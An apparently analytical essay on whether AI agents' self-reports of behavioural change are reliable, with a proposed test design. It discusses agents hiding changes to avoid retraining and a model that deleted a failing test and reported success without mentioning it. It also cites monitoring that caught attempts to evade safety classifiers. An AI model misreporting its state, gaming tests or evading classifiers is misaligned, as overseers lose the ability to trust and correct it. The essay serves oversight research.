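The likelihood ratios are only as accurate as the error rates behind them, and training can invalidate those rates. An update may change what the agent says about itself as well as what it does, so the hit rate measured on the old version may not apply to the new one. This is a problem because the supervisor most wants to question the agent after an update.

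Rewarding self-reports can also make them less accurate. Pan and colleagues warn that if stated confidence helps decide which proposals survive, it becomes a target for optimization and no longer describes the system. The risk depends on what is rewarded. Zeng and colleagues improved their models' self-predictions by rewarding those that matched measured behavior. Rewarding an agent for passing its monthly review would be much riskier, since the agent would earn the reward by reporting "unchanged" whether or not that was true. Pan and colleagues suggest grading reports on cases not used in selection, but they have not tested the idea.

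An agent may also have an incentive to misreport, for example if admitting a change leads the shop to replace or retrain it. Suppose an agent with a 35% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate starts hiding half of the changes it detects. The probability that it has changed would rise from 14.6% to 17.8% when it reports no change, and fall from 64% to 47% when it reports one. An evaluator who measured the agent's error rates when it had no such incentive would overestimate the reliability of both answers.

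Distinguishing misreporting from ignorance is difficult. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, so they can admit to something without revealing what it was. The technique recovered no useful information where direct questions had failed. That fits ignorance better than simple reluctance, but Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out deliberate misreporting.

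Repeated self-reports are weaker evidence of stability when an agent copies its earlier answers. Suppose a supervisor suspects that a January update changed the agent and asks about it every month. The agent writes "behavior unchanged" in its notes, then reads the note the next month and repeats it. If the supervisor treated twelve such answers as independent evidence, the estimated probability of a change would fall from 20% to below 0.3%. But the twelve answers may reflect only one judgment, which would justify lowering the estimate only to about 15%. Deleting the notes would not fully solve this, because a model with the same weights tends to give the same answer to the same question. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were stable across repeated questions, even though they were mostly poor.

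Finally, error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Opus 4.5's 35% hit rate fell to 9% for text inserted in an earlier turn. At that rate, with no false alarms, an assurance would lower the supervisor's 20% estimate only to 18.5%. Pan and colleagues found that Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.655 within the evolutionary search but 0.510, close to chance, when the model made one guess after another. Its calibration was also worse there, and differences in the difficulty of the guesses explained only about 40% of the calibration gap.

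### Self-reports in system cards

AI companies describe how they tested many of their new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, uses self-reports extensively, but mostly to study the model's possible welfare. Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed the model around 50 times about each of 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory.

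In 83% of the interviews, the model expressed concern that its self-reports were unreliable because they came from its training. When the interviewer asked why, 96% of the explanations mentioned that Anthropic has an interest in their content. In 57%, the model expressed concern that training could make it give particular answers regardless of its true internal state.

These interviews did not ask whether the model's behavior had changed, and 83% is not an error rate. A disclaimer that appears in most interviews also provides little evidence about whether any one answer is accurate. If the refund agent adds "but I can't be sure my self-reports are accurate" equally often to true and false statements, the disclaimer's likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't help distinguish them.

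The disclaimers may themselves come from training. Anthropic traced the model's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences using influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. The traces often led to training data about that same uncertainty. Anthropic considers some hedging appropriate because the model probably lacks reliable introspective access, but describes the amount as excessive.

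Anthropic gives several reasons for trusting this model's reports slightly more than those of earlier models. Its answers were less formulaic, and leading questions swayed it less. The emotions it expressed also correlated with measurements of emotion-related activity inside the model (0.18 to 0.46). The first two findings show that the reports are not simply recited or suggested, but only the third compares them with something other than more reports. Anthropic still considers the reliability of self-reports highly uncertain and expects the same for future models.

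Other results in the card support that caution. Anthropic asked the model to choose between a measure for its own welfare and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. With neutral wording, the model chose the welfare measure 59% of the time. When Anthropic presented the question as coming from its model welfare team, the figure rose above 80%. A supervisor who compares answers from two different months should therefore keep everything about the question the same, including who appears to be asking.

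Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that Anthropic invited to assess the model, compared the model's stated task preferences with its choices. These preferences were largely consistent. Among harmless tasks, however, they only weakly predicted the model's choices. It tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

A model's report can be true and still mislead, as happened in one case from training. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test. It then correctly reported that all five tests passed, but did not mention the deletion. Anthropic found the deletion in the transcript. Similarly, the refund agent could report that it had resolved every dispute on time without mentioning that it had stopped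 checking receipts.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the concern the model expressed most often was the integrity of its own self-reports. The model frequently noted that it could not introspect reliably. Yet Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A model that acknowledges the limits of its introspection evidently may still not express doubt about a particular answer when it should.

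On safety, Anthropic relies mainly on evidence other than the model's self-reports. It ran automated audits of Opus 5's behavior and monitored the model's use inside the company. The monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Other developers may treat self-reports differently.

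### A test for reports of change

Before a supervisor could know how much weight to give an agent's report that its behavior is stable, someone would have to measure how often such reports are wrong. This requires deliberately changing the behavior of some agents, leaving others unchanged, and asking all of them whether their behavior has changed. Each change needs a matching control, a similar modification that doesn't affect behavior, so that an agent cannot succeed just by detecting that it was modified.

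| Type of change | Planted change | Unchanged control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tune the agent to approve more claims | Give the same weights a new version name |
| Instructions or notes | Raise the sum the agent can refund without human approval | Reword the rule without changing its meaning |
| Long session | Use sessions in which reruns show drift | Use equally long sessions in which they show none |
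| Temperature | Raise the temperature | Restart the software at the same temperature |

Evaluators should confirm every label with reruns, because a planted change may fail to affect behavior and a control may change by accident. Ning and Li's measure of change can detect both problems given enough runs.

The test should also use each version of the agent both as a changed agent and as an unchanged one, as in the two-shop example. Without logs, each version's hit rate and false alarm rate should then be equal, apart from chance. A clear difference would mean the test had leaked a clue, such as a date or version name.

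Evaluators should then repeat the test with logs and give the same logs, version names and question to an outside observer, preferably a near-identical copy of the agent.

The sample must be large enough for the intended use. An agent with a 35% hit rate would need a false alarm rate below about 0.5% for its admission of a change to raise the probability of one from 20% to 95%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 650 unchanged controls with no false alarms. Distinguishing the agent's 35% hit rate from an observer's 25% would take roughly 330 planted changes for each, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same cases.

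Evaluators should publish the hit rate and false alarm rate for each type of change, with confidence intervals, because an average could hide a complete failure on one type. An agent might detect nearly every edit to its instructions by comparing two texts, yet miss every change to its weights. Evaluators should also report the exact wording of the question and which records the agent could read. They should keep the test cases out of training and repeat the test after each update.
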